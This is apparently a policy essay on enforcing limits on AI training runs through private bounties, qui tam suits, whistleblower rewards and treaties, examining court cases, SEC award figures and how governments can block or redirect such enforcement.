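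Bail bounty hunters, who catch defendants who have skipped court, show how private pursuit can work across state and national borders. *Abolishing Bounty Hunters* (Hammill, 2022) describes hunters from Pennsylvania who allegedly burst into a home in Buffalo, New York, around midnight and held a pregnant woman and a three-year-old at gunpoint. The man they wanted did not live there. In an earlier case, a Buffalo police officer died while helping a hunter pursue someone wanted in Maryland. Because of extradition rules, the city's police would not otherwise have arrested that person. Only the United States and the Philippines allow this kind of bounty hunting. In 1981, two American hunters seized a man in Toronto and took him to Florida, and Canada convicted them of kidnapping.

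An AI bounty scheme would pay enforcers for proof, not for capturing people. Enforcers would still have a reason to capture a target if a court couldn't convict that person until someone brought them within its reach, or if the convicted person had to pay the bounty directly, as Extinction Bounties proposes. A bounty law should therefore deny payment to anyone who used force or deception to bring a target into the country. The court should also dismiss the case, because a rival company might pay for an abduction even if no one could collect the bounty.

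### State-run projects and relocation

Private enforcement is hardest against a government that runs a dangerous AI project itself. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. Selling access to a model would probably count as commercial, but training one for an army probably would not.

Even a plaintiff who gets past immunity may struggle to collect. In March 2025, a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion, more than the $20.1 billion AI fine, for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case and refused to accept the result, so Missouri had to look for Chinese property it could legally seize. American law gives extra protection to military property and the assets of foreign central banks.

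An insider at a state project also risks far more than their career. Under Chinese criminal law, giving state secrets to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment. In 1986, the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme. An Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where other agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A $100 million bounty is worth little to someone who can't leave the country or protect their family.

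American insiders would have a similar problem with a foreign bounty. US law protects people who confidentially reveal trade secrets to American officials to report a crime, but not those who reveal them to foreign officials. An engineer in California who reported an AI company to a regulator abroad might face prosecution for economic espionage.

Private developers might relocate to a country without a ban. They would need chips, electricity and staff there, so the move would be slow and visible. The government they left could still regulate its own citizens. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines, collected from property in the United States, on an American in France who had ignored orders to testify. An AI law could fine citizens who worked on a banned project abroad. The fines would deter engineers who hoped to return, but the developer could hire other people.

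### Bounties under a treaty

A treaty could remove most of these obstacles between the countries that signed it. Each country would ban the same training runs, so courts in the developer's own country could hear the case, and each would promise to share evidence and enforce the others' fines. Governments can also agree to set aside the rule against enforcing foreign punishments. European Union countries already enforce many of one another's fines of €70 or more, including traffic fines, though enforcing a $20.1 billion fine would take far more trust in foreign judges.

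Using citizens to police a treaty is an old idea. Around 1960, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, suggested that governments that agreed to disarm should urge their scientists and engineers to report secret violations. He seems to have had large cash rewards in mind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the bomb project, later argued that a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons should make reporting violations a legal right and a civic duty.

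Recent proposals for AI treaties rely more on hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would depend mainly on tracking chips and inspecting the places that hold them. This makes sense for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Paid informants would be more useful for finding unregistered chips or research that used little computing power.

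An international fund could pay such informants without waiting for a fine. The United States already has paid for information about terrorism and other threats without first having to win a lawsuit. In 2003, it paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. If 30 countries equally split a $100 million reward for exposing a secret AI project, each would pay about $3.3 million. The fund would need its own way to check evidence, and the treaty would have to offer informants and their families asylum as well as money.

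A reward could expose a government's violation but could not make that government stop. Other countries would have to respond with inspections, sanctions or an end to chip sales. They could also restrict trade with countries that refused to sign the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Trade restrictions would hurt a country that imported its chips much more than one that made its own.

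## Government control over private enforcers

Governments can also defeat a bounty scheme at home, because private enforcers depend on officials at almost every step. The SEC decides which tips to investigate. The Justice Department joined the suits that have produced 87% of the money from qui tam cases. Even in New York's idling programme, the finance department had to pursue Amazon before the company paid.

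If officials keep tight control over private enforcers, a government that sympathises with the offenders can stop enforcement. Under looser control, no elected official answers for how private people use the government's power to punish, and American courts may also strike down the scheme.

### How the government can end a relator's suit

Under the False Claims Act, the government can take over a relator's suit at the start, or later if it shows good cause. The leading case on when it can then end the suit is *Polansky* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a consulting company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government declined to join and let him carry on for years, then asked the court to end the case because it expected the burden to outweigh any recovery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the government, and judges must now grant such requests in "all but the most exceptional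 cases".

The government has used this power sparingly. The Justice Department told Senator Grassley in 2019 that it had tried to dismiss 45 qui tam suits since the start of 2018, less than 4% of the number filed in that time. Even that was more than usual, because an internal memo had just encouraged the department's lawyers to seek more dismissals. Several of the 45 were the near-identical suits that the Washington Legal Foundation complained about. But the low overall rate is weak evidence of what the government would do when a suit threatens something it badly wants.

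Brook Jackson's suit threatened Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. In September 2020, a company called Ventavia hired her to help run three of the vaccine's trial sites. Pfizer had recently agreed to supply the government with 100 million doses. Jackson reported problems to her supervisors and then to the US drug regulator. Ventavia dismissed her the day she contacted the regulator, about two weeks after she started. She sued, and eventually alleged that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data.

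The government first declined to join Jackson's suit, then intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims were weak and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the case would burden its agencies with requests for documents. In November 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, with Judge Don Willett (2026) writing the opinion. Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her.

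No court tried the former employee's allegations, and the government, which ended the case, was also the customer. It may well have been right about the merits, and few officials would want one person to be able to disrupt a vaccination campaign. But it could just as easily say that a suit against an AI developer conflicted with defence policy.

### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

Some defendants argue that the government has too little control over relators. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to get larger payments. The government declined to join. In 2024, the defendants argued that the Constitution does not let a private person bring such a suit.

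They made three arguments from Article II, which sets out the president's powers. The first was that relators exercise so much federal authority that they count as officers, whom the president would have to appoint. The second was that the president can't take care that the laws are faithfully executed, as Article II requires, without enough control over the people enforcing them. The third was that Article II vests the executive power in the president, so Congress can't give part of it to a private person.

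In September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal district judge in Florida, accepted the first argument and dismissed the case. She held that Zafirov was exercising "core executive power" (ruling reproduced in vLex's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Fla. Med. Assocs., LLC*). According to Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*, no federal court had previously found the FCA's qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

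The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, vacated the ruling on 1 September 2026. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2026) wrote that relators do not hold a continuing position, so the court did not need to decide how much authority they exercise. A relator's role ends with the case, and the only pay is a share of the winnings. Branch compared relators to a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee and might have done 50 examinations in a year or none. The Supreme Court had held that the surgeon was not an officer.

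The defendants' better comparison was to the independent counsel, a special prosecutor whom the Supreme Court treated as an officer even though the job covered only one task. Branch answered that a successor took over the same investigation when an independent counsel resigned, whereas nobody can replace a relator who gives up. This reasoning would probably protect professional enforcers too, since the court accepted that a relator might bring several cases in a year.

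The court sent the other two arguments back to the district court. According to Akerman, Zafirov responds that qui tam suits add to the president's power because they give the government a third option besides suing at its own expense or doing nothing. It can let a well-informed person sue at private expense and monitor the case. The government can also do much more than monitor. In August 2025, for example, the Justice Department told another appeals court that the $1.6 billion verdict against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary resulted from legal errors, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

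Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter in *Polansky*, thought the government could not dismiss a suit after declining to join it at the start. He also saw substantial arguments that qui tam suits violate Article II, because a relator represents the interests of the United States without being part of its government. These views are compatible, because a relator seems to take on more of the president's job when the government has less power to stop the suit. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the constitutional question was serious, and in 2025 Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas, urged the Court to consider it in a suitable case.

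*Zafirov* might become that case. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expected a petition to the Supreme Court. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that the Court may be less likely to accept one because the appeals courts agree and part of the case is unfinished. Similar challenges are before the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

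Defenders of qui tam suits rely heavily on history. The first Congress passed several qui tam laws, and a 1794 law against the slave trade gave half of some penalties to whoever sued. The government conceded in *Zafirov* that the practice would raise "substantial questions" if it "were a recent development". Congress could defend a qui tam law for AI as an old method applied to a new subject, but it would find it much harder to defend a federal version of Hanson's scheme, in which private enforcers would prosecute nearly all crime.

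Even if the defendants eventually win their constitutional challenge, relators may still be able to sue. The government argues that courts should then remove the legal limits on its control over qui tam suits and leave the rest of the law in place. The added control would satisfy the Constitution, but it would also make it easier for politicians to stop enforcement.

States could avoid the Article II problem by passing their own AI bounty laws, because Article II limits only the federal government. Congress could avoid it by paying informants and leaving all enforcement to an agency, as it did with the SEC, but the scheme would then depend on how actively that agency chose to enforce the law.

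### Why SEC awards have swung so widely

Recent SEC enforcement figures in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) show how much an agency's output can change in two years.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Whistleblower awards | People who received awards | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
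| 2026 | 348 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Politics might explain the drop in 2025, since a new administration took office that January. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year, and the share of final decisions that granted an award fell from about 35% to about 16%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the agency denied all 24 claims it decided. Only one other first quarter since 2016 had ended without an award, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

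Much of this drop may have little to do with policy. A single award of about $98 million, which two people shared, inflated the 2024 total. Without it, the SEC would have awarded $157 million that year, almost exactly what it awarded in 2026. The empty first quarter included a 43-day federal government shutdown. The agency also lost 17% of its staff during fiscal year 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026), though cutting staff is a political decision.

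The denials may even have been a good sign. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, interprets them as the SEC clearing a backlog of weak claims. McKessy now represents whistleblowers, so he has no obvious reason to excuse the agency. In the same year as the denials, SEC staff made 82 preliminary recommendations to grant awards, which probably contributed to the recovery in 2026.

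The SEC was not short of money. Its award fund paid out $170 million in fiscal year 2025, much more than the $60 million of new awards, and still held $319 million at the end. Nor does the government seem to oppose rewards in general. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme for derivatives markets, granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million, as Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, announced in September. (The match with the SEC's total is a coincidence.)

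The SEC published its whistleblower report for fiscal year 2026 on 16 November. Smoak found that it gave little detail and thinks the agency has become stingier with individual awards, while continuing to support the programme.

The fall in enforcement actions is more worrying for future informants. The 2026 awards mostly reflect cases that the SEC brought in earlier years, and it brought 40% fewer cases in 2026 than in 2024. Its 2026 orders came to $860 million, excluding money that a court treated as already paid in another case. Informants would receive $258 million if they earned the maximum 30% on every dollar, but they contribute to only some of the cases. WilmerHale says the agency's leaders regard the past year as a starting point, and expects them to push staff to do more.

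An AI engineer deciding whether to report would have trouble telling which explanation was right. In late 2025, someone with a $5 million career to lose would have seen awards fall by 75% and then stop for three months. Even if the cause was a harmless backlog, the drop could have persuaded that person to stay quiet. The engineer would also have to guess how future officials will act, because the government may change before the agency decides on an award.

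### How officials can redirect private enforcers

Officials can also steer private enforcers towards new targets without changing the law. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A false certification could count as fraud against the government. That May, the Justice Department created the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases under the False Claims Act, and it urged private individuals to file suits themselves for a share of any money recovered.

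If a court treated all of a university's $500 million in grants as obtained by fraud, the university could owe $1.5 billion, and a relator who had sued alone could receive up to $450 million. The known results are much smaller. The Justice Department opened an investigation of Harvard's admissions under the Act, and in April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million to settle allegations about its diversity practices, without a court finding it liable. Because new qui tam suits are secret, outsiders can't tell how many relators have answered the department's call.

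Both parties have redirected the Act in this way. In 2021, the Biden administration started a similar initiative against contractors with poor cybersecurity, which few people found controversial. Elected governments are supposed to choose priorities, and a relator still has to convince a court that the target broke the law. But a university that could owe $1.5 billion may drop lawful programmes rather than risk losing in court.

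An administration could easily redirect an AI bounty in the same way. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write this requirement into their contracts. A relator could accuse a developer of lying about its model's neutrality, and an administration could encourage such suits against companies it disliked. A vague duty to build "safe" AI would give the administration even more freedom. A limit on computing power would be much harder to redirect, because the number of operations in a training run does not depend on an administration's political views.

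### When the government needs the developer

Governments have more reason to protect AI developers than to protect most companies accused of fraud. A hospital that overcharges Medicare takes the government's money, whereas a developer that exceeds a training limit may be building something the government wants. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government also bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel that year, so it profits when demand for chips rises. If officials believe that China will train a dangerous model anyway, they may see a $20.1 billion fine on an American developer as helping China.

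Government officials could block a bounty case in several ways. They could hold back investigators, as the Commerce Department reportedly did over Megaspeed. They could also declare the evidence secret. In the 1990s, the engineer Nira Schwartz brought a qui tam suit accusing the defence contractor TRW of faking tests of a missile-defence sensor. A court dismissed it in 2003 after the government argued that the case would expose state secrets. An engineer who reported a faked safety test on a military AI model could lose for the same reason.

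These powers weaken Hanson's argument that competing enforcers would expose what officials cover up. Competition does not help if the official who can dismiss the case works for the developer's biggest customer. Under Hanson's full scheme, officials could not dismiss cases, but legislators would still set the bounty and could cut it to a dollar.

Congress could let officials dismiss an AI suit only for listed reasons and require them to publish their reasons. It could also let judges reject a dismissal that mainly served the government's interests as a customer. But each limit would reduce the president's control over relators, which would strengthen the constitutional case against the law.

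Separating the bounty from the penalty would be a safer reform. An independent panel of technical experts could check an insider's evidence and pay the bounty from a fund after confirming a violation, even if the government chose not to punish the developer. The panel could send its findings to Congress and, where secrecy allowed, publish them. Insiders would no longer need to guess whether officials wanted to hear about a violation, and officials would have to defend their inaction, although the reform would not stop the project.

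State laws would provide another safeguard, since a developer with allies in the federal government may have none in the governments of California or New York. But a state could also use its bounty against developers for political reasons, and the more states have such laws, the more likely it is that at least one will do so.
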